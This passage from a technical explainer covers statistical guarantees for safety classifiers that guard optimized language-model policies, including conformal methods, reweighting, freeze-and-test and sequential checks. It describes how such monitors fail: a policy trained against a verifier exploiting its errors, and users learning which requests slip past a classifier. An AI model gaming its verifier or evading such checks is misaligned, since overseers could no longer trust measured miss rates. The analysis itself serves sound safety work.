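and uses the lowest threshold at which this is within the limit. The new output counts as a miss because nobody knows its label yet. Leaving it out would break the guarantee. In a small example from Pournaderi, with ten equally weighted calibration points and a 90% target, the true coverage without this allowance is 9/11, or 82%.

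With the allowance, an output with a large ratio can use up the whole limit by itself. For example, with best-of-100, 10,000 labels and a limit of 0.5%, any output with a ratio above about 50 contributes more than the limit even if the calibration data contain no misses, so the developer has to block it whatever its score. Half of the outputs that best-of-100 returns have ratios that high.

In the wing-noise experiment, weighting by the true ratios raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, against a target of 90%. The theorem requires that the base policy can produce every output the new policy can, and that the new policy does not depend on the calibration data.

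### When the calibration data helped to choose the policy

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains the second requirement. Under ordinary covariate shift, the test distribution is fixed in advance and does not depend on which calibration data the developer drew.

The recomputed bound may not hold if the labels also influence which policy is released. A developer might train the classifier on the labelled outputs and then optimize the policy against that classifier. Or they might train several policies, reweight the same labels for each, and release the most strongly optimized one whose estimate is within the limit. This second procedure favours policies whose estimates are too low. If ten policies all exceed the limit and each has a 10% chance of appearing to meet it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will appear to, assuming independent errors.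 Estimates from the same labels are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Fannjiang and colleagues solve the first problem, feedback covariate shift, by changing the weights. For each calibration point, their method swaps that point with the new one, retrains the model, and computes the point's ratio from the design distribution that would have resulted. The new point's label is unknown, so the method repeats the calculation for every possible label. With 3,000 labelled outputs and two labels, harmful and safe, this requires 6,002 training runs. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two standard statistical models, a shortcut reduces the number to one fit per data point, but no shortcut exists for a language model.

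If changing one data point barely affects the design distribution, these weights are close to the ordinary ones. A developer with plenty of labels can also avoid the problem by keeping the calibration data out of training, as in the running example.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on fluorescent proteins. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and an earlier team had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a regression model on 96, 192 or 384 of these, then sampled new proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This is the formula for a KL-penalized policy with a uniform base policy and η = 1/λ. Over 2,000 trials per setting, the intervals met their 90% coverage target, and the highest coverage was 92.4%.

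The intervals became wider as optimization got stronger. With λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training proteins, many covered the entire range of brightness in the data. For red fluorescence, increasing λ beyond 2 made the whole interval less likely to lie above the brightness of a natural parent protein. An engineer could not have seen this from the predictions alone, because the predicted brightness kept rising with λ.

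A second experiment used data splitting, with 10,000 calibration points and a neural network trained on more than seven million virus-shell proteins. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every strength of optimization. But at the strongest level, more than 17% of the designed proteins received an infinite interval, equivalent to a threshold that blocks everything.

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose the strength of optimization. Prinster and colleagues point out that this brings back the second problem, because the guarantee applies only to a policy chosen without looking at the intervals.

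### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues' method makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It has five steps:

1. The developer starts from a safe policy π0, whose true miss rate is at most the limit α, and labels a sample of its outputs.
2. They train an optimized policy π by any method.
3. For each cap c, they define a capped policy, with probabilities proportional to the smaller of π(y) and c·π0(y). A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.
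4. Starting from the smallest cap, they calculate the reweighted miss rate of the capped policy, counting the next output as a miss with the largest possible weight. They raise the cap until this figure exceeds α and keep the last cap that passed.
5. In deployment, they draw an output from π and accept it with probability c·π0(y)/π(y), or always if that is above 1. After a rejection, they draw again.

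The last step, rejection sampling, produces exactly the capped policy without retraining. In the running example, a cap of 1.11 accepts every output of the other three kinds but only 41% of misses. The miss rate falls from 0.14% to 0.056%, and only about one draw in 1,200 is rejected. This works well because misses have the highest density ratio. If safe outputs had the highest ratio, the cap would mostly remove those instead.

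The search must go upward because the miss rate can both rise and fall as the cap loosens. Prinster and colleagues build on conformal risk control, which requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the developer changes the setting. Their version instead requires every cap up to the chosen one to pass.

The theorem bounds the average miss rate in deployment:

average miss rate ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

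Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration output is replaced by another. The proof works because the capped policy changes gradually with the cap, so doubling the cap changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of two. The policies must also be able to produce the same outputs, which a developer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one.

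The extra term matters much more for rare errors. If ε is 1%, a limit of 20% becomes 20.8%, but a limit of 0.1% becomes 1.1%. Bounding rare errors also takes many labels, because the next output alone adds about c/n to the estimate. With a cap of c = 100, a limit of 0.1% therefore requires at least 100,000 labels, even if none of them is a miss.

The running example also shows that a guarantee on the average miss rate can hold while some developers exceed the limit. With no misses in 3,000 labels and a largest ratio of 2.73, the calculated miss rate of the uncapped policy is 2.73/3,003, or 0.091%. That is within the 0.1% limit, so the method releases the policy without a cap, although its true miss rate is 0.14%. Because 22% of calibration sets contain no misses, 22% of developers would exceed the limit in this way. With one miss, the method chooses a cap of 1.5 and the true rate is 0.075%.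 With two or more, it stays at or very near the base policy, and the true rate is about 0.05%. The average true rate over all calibration sets is about 0.08%, which is within the limit.

### Three experiments

Prinster and colleagues' first experiment tests the upward search on a threshold, not on a policy. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to 4,851 medical questions. A filter removes claims in which the model has low confidence, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This share can rise when the filter gets stricter, because the filter may remove true claims. Over 25 random splits, the method kept the average share at or below each of 20 targets, from 0.5% to 10%. It retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, so the experiment controlled the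 share of claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled false.

In the second experiment, a learner chose which data points to label next in three regression problems (robot-arm movement, wing noise and medical spending). It preferred points its model was uncertain about, which were also the ones most likely to violate an artificial constraint. Each run started with only about ten calibration points, and the learner made ten choices. The method kept violations at the 20% limit while the model's prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without any control.

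The third experiment is the closest to training a language model against a score. A model with 14 million parameters proposed improved sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial version of protein design, and the team retrained it on the results for up to 20 rounds. The share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit with it. The best results came with limits above 60%, where the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences.

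The two experiments that control a policy had limits of 20% or more, at least 200 times the 0.1% in the running example. They also used approximate weights, because the exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the calibration data. The team treated all past data as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies and estimated the largest weight from samples. The theorem doesn't cover either approximation.

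### Long outputs and unfamiliar ones

KL divergence gives a quick check on whether reweighting is worth trying. The average density ratio over the new policy's outputs is 1 + χ², and the KL divergence is the average of that ratio's logarithm. An average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm, so 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, and reweighting n labels gives an effective sample size of at most n·e^(−KL). Wang measured divergences of 5.0 to 7.3 nats in policies trained against a mathematics judge. With 10,000 labels, the effective sample size is at most 67 at 5.0 nats and 7 at 7.3 nats. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, some policies moved about 200 nats, and no realistic number of labels would be enough.

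Longer outputs make this worse, because the density ratio of a text is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If 1 + χ² is 1.02 for each token and the tokens shift independently, then 1 + χ² for a text of 500 tokens is about 20,000, and 10,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 0.5.

Best-of-n avoids the problem because its ratios depend only on the rank of an output's score. An exactly optimized KL-penalized policy also avoids it, because its ratios depend on the prompt and the score. A real training run also changes wording and style, which can make the ratios vary enormously without affecting the miss rate. When the shift acts only through some simple feature of the data, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest weighting by the ratio for that feature alone. Here the feature could be the classifier's score, but this is valid only if the mix of outputs at each score stays the same.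 Training may change that mix by making harmful outputs more common at a given score.

Reweighting fails without warning when the new policy favours something the base policy almost never writes. Suppose one kind of miss rises from one in a million outputs to 1%, a density ratio of 10,000. A calibration set of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these misses, and the estimate of p is then zero. In nearly all the remaining cases it contains one, and the estimate is 100%. These estimates average to the correct 1%, but that doesn't help a developer who has only one calibration set. When the set contains none of these misses, its density ratios are all close to 1 and suggest an effective sample size of nearly 10,000, although the true figure is 99.

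A developer can detect this without labels by drawing outputs from the new policy and calculating their ratios, because about one in a hundred will have a ratio of 10,000. A cap of c = 100 also helps, because it keeps this kind of miss to about 0.01% of outputs. The capped policy never produces anything the base policy can't, whether a harmful output or the improvement the developer wanted.

Conformal Policy Control also assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same. If users start asking different things, Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating or accepting some loss of control.

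### When the ratio is an estimate

When users' prompts shift, or when the model provides only samples, the developer has to estimate the density ratios, commonly by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The estimated ratio for an input is proportional to the odds that the input is new. For example, if the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1.

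Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratios this way for the wing-noise data, and average coverage was 91.0%, about the same as with the true ratios. One of their two estimators, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implied an infinite ratio, so they limited its predicted probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) turns such limits into a method with a guarantee. It caps ratios at a chosen value, estimates the average amount removed, and tightens the target by that amount plus an allowance for estimation error. In effect, it counts the whole amount removed as error. For the one-in-a-million miss, capping ratios at 100 would remove 0.99 percentage points, so a developer with a limit of 0.1% could not certify anything.

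Researchers usually estimate the ratios on separate data, to keep the weights independent of the labels they multiply. Pournaderi shows that for ratio models with a fixed number of parameters, fitting on the calibration inputs does no harm in large samples and can give a more precise result than using the true ratios.

None of this ensures that a guarantee that holds on average will hold for the one calibration set a developer has. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes a method for choosing a threshold that is meant to meet the limit for 95% of calibration sets. The method multiplies each weight by a random number, rescales the weights and recalculates the risk at every threshold. After repeating this many times, it chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit in 95% of the repetitions. The table shows how often the risk exceeded a 10% limit in three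 tests with estimated ratios.

| Test | Ignoring the shift | Weighting, guarantee on the average | Lou and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Images of clothing | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

The drawback was that prediction intervals in the simulated regression were 22% wider than with ordinary weighting. In another simulation, with only ten calibration points, the method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials. In the same simulation, the failure rate from ignoring the shift rose from 28% with ten calibration points to 100% with 250.

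The 6.5% failure rate for clothing images depended on a good model of the ratio. When Lou and Luo gave that model only the image classifier's raw class probabilities, without summary measures of its uncertainty, the failure rate rose to 28.0%. The estimated weights were too even, so the problem didn't show up in the effective sample size, which stayed near 80% of the full sample.

Lou and Luo also prove a bound on the risk in which one term is the average error in the weights multiplied by a measure of how much the chance of an error varies between inputs. That measure can be small in some prediction problems, but for a safety classifier it takes its largest value, 1/2, because a given output either is a miss or isn't. For this term to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the bound on the miss rate, the estimated weights would have to be within 0.002 of the true ones on average.

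## What can be guaranteed from fresh outputs of the optimized policy?

Reweighting estimates the optimized policy's miss rate from the base policy's outputs. A simpler option, if the developer can pay for new labels, is to stop all training, fix the classifier and its threshold, draw new outputs from the optimized policy, have experts label them, and compute an ordinary bound.

### Freezing the system and testing it

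In the running example, the trained policy has a true miss rate of 0.14%, so 3,000 fresh outputs would contain about four misses. Four misses give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, so the developer correctly can't certify the old limit of 0.1%. A sample with no misses would wrongly support that limit, but the chance of drawing one is below 2%.

This bound needs no stability condition. A frozen classifier θ has a single distribution D(θ), and the calculation assumes only that the test outputs and the future outputs are independent draws from it. L can be infinite, because it doesn't matter whether a slightly different classifier would have led to a completely different policy. The policy can also be hundreds of nats from the base policy, and the calculation doesn't require a density ratio. The test estimates the performative risk directly, with the kind of evidence that Lamparth and colleagues'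 audit theorem requires.

A developer can also use the fresh labels to reset the threshold, provided the policy doesn't train against the new one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies safeguards for the tool calls of language models, shows that recalibrating on labelled samples from the new distribution removes the error that the shift caused. A conformal threshold for an error limit α needs at least 1/α − 1 labels, which is 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, the only valid setting is to block everything. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) used 82 calibration problems from a programming benchmark, which were too few for an error limit of 1%.

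### What ends the guarantee

The guarantee no longer holds if the policy is trained further, because the policy then produces a different distribution of outputs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) makes this point about models that keep learning after deployment, where a test calibrated before an update doesn't carry over to the updated model. If the developer can bound how much a small update changes the output distribution, the guarantee weakens by a limited amount. For example, if no output becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, a certified error bound of 0.1% becomes 0.12%.

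Changing the threshold ends the guarantee only if the developer then trains the policy against it. Otherwise, the developer can recount the misses at the new threshold using the same labelled outputs.

Users can invalidate the guarantee even if the developer changes neither the policy nor the classifier. They may learn which requests get harmful answers past the classifier and send more of them. The prompts would then no longer come from the distribution sampled for the test.

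It is therefore sensible to keep labelling a random sample of live traffic, but repeated checks need a statistical correction. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 0.1%. A single test of 3,000 outputs has a 5% chance of finding no misses and wrongly supporting a lower rate. Suppose also that a developer who finds a miss keeps labelling, and would accept one miss in the first 4,740 outputs or two in the first 6,290. Each result alone gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1%, but the chance of passing at least one of the three checks is about 9.4%.

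Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a correction designed for a single sample size will fail infinitely often if a developer reapplies it as the data grow. They derive a larger correction that holds at every sample size at once with a chosen probability. For a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, their formula gives no usable threshold until the developer has about 7,200 labels, even if none is a miss. From then on, the developer can check after every new label. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it covers a frozen system whose users don't change.

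### Choosing among checkpoints

A training run usually saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one. Suppose there are 20, each with a true miss rate of 0.1%, and the developer tests each on 3,000 fresh outputs and releases one that had no misses in its test. The chance that at least one checkpoint has no misses is 64%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats such a choice as testing many hypotheses. Each candidate's hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds the limit, and the developer may release the candidate only after rejecting that hypothesis. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 checkpoints, each test may pass a bad checkpoint at most 0.25% of the time, which takes ln(0.0025)/ln(0.999), or about 6,000 clean labels instead of 3,000. The developer can then release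 any checkpoint that passes, including the one that looks most helpful on the same data.

Testing 20 checkpoints doubles the number of labels needed for each, from 3,000 to 6,000. The total is 120,000 because each checkpoint produces different outputs and needs its own labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly consider settings such as thresholds, which can all be tested on one set of labelled data. The stricter test also rejects more good checkpoints. One with a true miss rate of 0.02% has a 55% chance of no misses in 3,000 outputs but only a 30% chance in 6,000.

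The final test needs fewer clean labels if the checkpoint is picked first, using automatic scores or a separate set of labels, and only that checkpoint is tested. No correction is then needed, so 3,000 clean labels are enough.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer sets an order before seeing the data and stops at the first failure. Every test can use the full 5%, because certifying any bad candidate requires passing the first bad one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. For thresholds on a frozen policy, the natural order is from strict to loose. For checkpoints, it could be from least to most optimized, but the miss rate can rise and later fall during training, and the developer would then stop before reaching the later good checkpoints.

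If a policy fails and the developer trains it further and tests it again, fresh labels keep each test valid, but the chances of a mistake add up over the attempts. Khosravi and Huo allow any number of attempts by giving attempt j a share of the 5% proportional to 1/j². For a 0.1% limit, the first attempt then requires about 3,500 clean labels, the second 4,900 and the tenth 8,100.

Reusing one labelled set is riskier, as a developer might do when revising the classifier while the policy stays frozen. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that reusing a test set adaptively easily leads to overfitting to it. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), the number of labels needed for k tests grows only as log k if the developer fixes all the tests in advance. If each test depends on earlier answers, the number grows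 in proportion to k, or as √k if the developer adds random noise to the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for machine learning competitions, where teams adjust their submissions to a public leaderboard. The method keeps the leaderboard accurate by limiting what repeated submissions can reveal.

Mixing old test cases into a new calibration set doesn't help if the classifier has trained on them. In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a series of thresholds where each stage can refit its scores using data from earlier stages. A refitted model can give the cases it has seen unusually good scores, so at worst each reused case shifts the valid threshold by one rank. The developer has to assume that this happens with every reused case, so those cases contribute nothing to the guarantee. With no fresh cases,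 the only valid threshold is the trivial one. Yang and colleagues therefore use new data after each refit. Their setting isn't performative, but the same problem arises when a developer retrains a safety classifier on its past mistakes and then tests it on them.

### A policy that keeps training

Some developers don't want to freeze the policy. Khosravi and Huo give the example of a hospital that updates a medical question-answering model every week and must keep the share of released answers that fail an automatic check below 5%. The check, which they call a verifier, looks for errors such as wrong dosages.

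The method keeps a running product, starting at 1, for each threshold on a fixed list of candidates. The product rises slightly when the threshold would release an answer that passes the check, and falls much more when the answer fails. If the threshold's true failure rate were above 5% in every round, the product would not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ would be at most δ. A high product is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe, and the method uses the most permissive threshold whose product is high enough. The model can change between rounds because each factor depends only on the current round and on choices made before it.

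The method can take a long time to certify anything. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the product has to reach about 490. Under Khosravi and Huo's rule for the size of each step, that takes around 2,200 passing answers in a row, or about six million with a limit of 0.1% instead of 5%. The largest step they permit would reduce the six million to about 12,000, but the developer would have to commit to that step in advance, and a single failure would then halve the product.

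Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 640 simulated streams of questions and in five experiments where the model kept training. Of the ten methods they compared directly, only theirs stayed valid in every setting without withholding everything.

However, the theorem's limit includes a term for how far the failure rate can drift between restarts, so the developer still has to know something about how quickly training changes the model. The guarantee also covers only failures that the verifier detects. The verifier supplies the reward in this kind of training, so a policy could learn to exploit the verifier's errors and stay within the limit while the policy's true error rate rises. A safety classifier used as both the reward and the verifier would have this problem.

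### Thresholds that provoke a response

Li and colleagues designed Performative Risk Control for settings where every new threshold changes the data. The method starts with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, then loosens it in rounds. In each round, the developer labels new cases and moves to the lowest threshold at which three terms add up to no more than the limit α: the loss on those cases, the sampling allowance, and the guard (τ times the size of the step). The rounds end when a step is smaller than a preset minimum.

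The sensitivity γ is the most that the distribution of losses can move per unit of change in the threshold. After a step of size s, the loss on the old data is at most α − τs, provided the sampling allowance was large enough. The population's response can add at most γs. The new loss is therefore at most

α − (τ − γ)·s

which is within the limit if τ is at least γ. The sampling allowance divides the permitted chance of failure among the maximum number of rounds, so with high probability all the thresholds are safe. The final loss is also within a chosen distance of α, so the procedure doesn't stop at a needlessly strict threshold. A larger τ makes the steps smaller and the process longer.

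Li and colleagues tested this on credit data. Their loss is the share of all applicants whom the bank accepts automatically and who later become seriously delinquent, so it has the same form as the miss rate. In their simulation, any applicant who could get under the cut-off by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. The limit was 30%, each round used 2,000 cases, and the permitted chance of failure was 10%. They calculated from the distribution of scores that γ was at most 1.38.

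Across 1,000 runs per setting, there were almost no failures at τ = 1 and τ = 2. The failure rate crossed the permitted 10% only between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, so the theoretical value of 1.38 was cautious for this population. The loss limit was also easy to meet, because accepting everyone would have given a loss of only about 43%, the share of applicants in the test data who were delinquent. A loss limit of 0.1% requires far more data. With up to ten rounds and a sampling allowance of half the limit, each round needs about 31,000 labels.

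If τ is too low, the loss can exceed the limit by up to (γ − τ)·s. For example, with a limit of 1%, a step from 0.95 to 0.90 and τ = 0.1, the loss could reach 3% if the true γ is 0.5. The next round's data would reveal this, but the procedure never raises the threshold. It would find no acceptable lower threshold, stop, and return the unsafe one. A developer should therefore add a rule for going back to an earlier threshold, or test the final threshold separately.

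A policy trained to pass the threshold can make any finite τ too low. In the running example, a threshold of 1 blocks everything, so training has no effect and the miss rate is zero. Suppose the developer has a limit of 1%, a sampling allowance of 0.2% and τ = 0.1. On the base policy's outputs, a threshold of 0.925 has a loss of 0.05%, and the guard adds 0.75%, so the procedure accepts it. But only the harmful outputs at 0.99 pass this threshold, so pass/fail training at η = 0.1 raises the miss rate to 92%. An AI developer can detect this increase by testing the newly trained policy before release, which the bank can't do.

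*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar response in control engineering. Designers calibrate safety margins on the errors a group of agents makes. Updating the margins changes the agents' control policies and may also change their errors, which can invalidate the guarantee. The remedy again includes an allowance for how much the errors can change.

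### A guarantee at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro instead want prediction sets that are valid on the data that a stable predictor f* produces. For a safety classifier, such a set could contain "safe", "harmful" or both, and it should contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

Retraining never reaches f* exactly, so their transfer theorem starts with a predictor at a distance of at most ε from it. The developer freezes this predictor, collects fresh labelled data under it, and sets a conformal threshold. The sets then contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α on that predictor's own data. This is the freeze-and-test argument, and it doesn't use L. Under f*, the data distribution differs by at most Lε in total variation, so no event changes its probability by more than that, and therefore

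coverage under f* ≥ 1 − α − Lε

With α = 10%, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, coverage is at least 89%, one percentage point less than the 90% target. The same loss matters much more for a rare error, because it would raise a 0.1% limit to 1.1%. But a developer who releases the frozen predictor doesn't need the second step, because users encounter that predictor's data rather than f*'s. The second step is needed only for a guarantee about a predictor that the developer hasn't reached yet.

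The theorem assumes that L is below 1. Neither step of the proof uses this condition, but it matters for getting close to f*.

### Two worlds that look alike

To prove that no method works for every distribution map with L ≥ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct two maps that are almost impossible to tell apart. There is one input, its label is 0 or 1, and the predictor is a number θ between 0 and 1. For a small number e, the chance that the label is 1 is

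- θ + e in the first world, but never more than 1 − e
- θ − e in the second world, but never less than e

Either chance changes by at most as much as θ does, so L = 1. Under squared error, retraining sets θ to the observed share of ones. With repeated retraining, θ rises until it stabilizes at 1 − e in the first world and falls until it stabilizes at e in the second. At these stable points, the label is almost always 1 in the first world and almost always 0 in the second, so the only useful valid prediction set is {1} in the first and {0} in the second.

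But at any given θ, the two chances differ by at most 2e. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 observations and e is 0.0005. At θ = 0.5, they would expect 500.5 ones in the first world and 499.5 in the second, but the count varies randomly by about 16 either way. Trying other values of θ doesn't help, because the total information from n observations is at most about 4ne, which is 2 nats here. If the developer collects more observations, we can choose a smaller e, so no fixed number of observations is enough for every pair of worlds. A method that has to be valid in both worlds can only return the set {0, 1}, which always contains the right answer but doesn't narrow it down.

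The result also covers any L above 1, because a map that satisfies a strict limit on sensitivity also satisfies a looser one. It rules out a single guarantee that holds for all such maps, but a particular map with a high L may still be easy. Freezing the predictor gives a valid guarantee on its own data in both worlds.

Below L = 1, guarantees at the stable point are possible but need more data. Suppose two worlds differ by a small amount d in the chance of a 1 at every θ, and both chances rise by L per unit of θ. Their stable points then differ by d/(1 − L), which is 2d at L = 0.5 and 10d at L = 0.9. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro give a retraining method that roughly matches this rate for well-behaved losses. The data needed for their more general method grows as about 1/(1 − L)³, so it needs about 8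 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and about 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9.

### Experiments at the stable point

In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, Mahrous and Di Pietro measured how many samples their method needed to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target. For L from 0 to 0.7, the number was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. This formula gives about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7, a 6.3-fold increase, whereas 1/(1 − L)² alone would increase 11-fold. In a second simulation, which varied the distance ε, coverage stayed above the limit in the transfer theorem as long as Lε was at most 0.3.

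They also tested the method on the two worlds from the impossibility proof, with e = 0.5/n. It failed in every run with 100 observations, in about 74% of runs with 500, and in every run with 5,000 or more. In the largest samples, nearly all the failures were sets containing both labels. More data didn't help because e shrank as n grew.

The most realistic experiment used credit data and simulated applicants who changed their features. A standard conformal method was calibrated on data from before those changes, and its coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation got stronger. Mahrous and Di Pietro's method stayed close to 90%, with wider intervals. But their method retrained the predictor and also calibrated it on fresh data, and the standard method did neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. The first step of the transfer theorem implies that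 fresh calibration alone would have been enough for a frozen predictor on its own data.

### Does the limit of 1 depend on the units?

It does, because L is the shift in the data per unit of distance between predictors, and the developer chooses the unit. If we write θ as a percentage in the two worlds above, distances between predictors become 100 times as large and L falls from 1 to 0.01, but the worlds are as hard to tell apart as before. Similarly, the same policy trained with η = 0.1 has L = 5 if scores run from 0 to 1 and L = 0.05 if they run from 0 to 100 (with η rescaled to match).

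The limit of 1 is therefore meaningful only on a fixed scale. In the impossibility proof, the predictor is a probability and the loss is squared error, so L equals the factor by which retraining multiplies a small difference between predictors. That factor has no units, and retraining stops converging when the factor reaches 1. Perdomo and colleagues' ratio ρ = Lβ/γ bounds the same factor. Changing the units of θ leaves ρ unchanged, because β and γ change along with L.

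Mahrous and Di Pietro use the same formula in their theorem for parametric models, but their β measures only how the slope of the average loss changes with the parameters, not with the data. With this definition, ρ does depend on the units and can be below 1 when retraining diverges. Their simulated outcomes are normal with mean 0.3 + 1.5θ and standard deviation 1. Each round of retraining on them multiplies the distance to the stable point by 1.5, so retraining diverges. But the data move by at most 0.6 in total variation per unit of θ, and β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.6. The theorem also needs a condition on how strongly the loss depends on the data, which Perdomo and colleagues' β provides.

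### What responds to what

The guarantees in this section also differ in what the developer adjusts and what responds to it.

| Method | What changes | What responds | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and test | Nothing | Nothing | The miss rate of the frozen system |
| Khosravi and Huo | The policy's weights and the threshold | The policy's outputs, through training | The share of released answers that fail the verifier |
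| Li and colleagues | The threshold | The applicants' features | The average loss at every threshold used |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | The predictor | The inputs and labels | Coverage on the stable predictor's data |

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's framework, the data depend on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold that the developer sets afterwards. Similarly, a policy trained on a classifier's raw score depends on the classifier but not on the threshold. A policy trained on a pass/fail reward does depend on the threshold, just as the applicants in Li and colleagues' experiment respond to it, so every new threshold requires another round of training and another set of labels.
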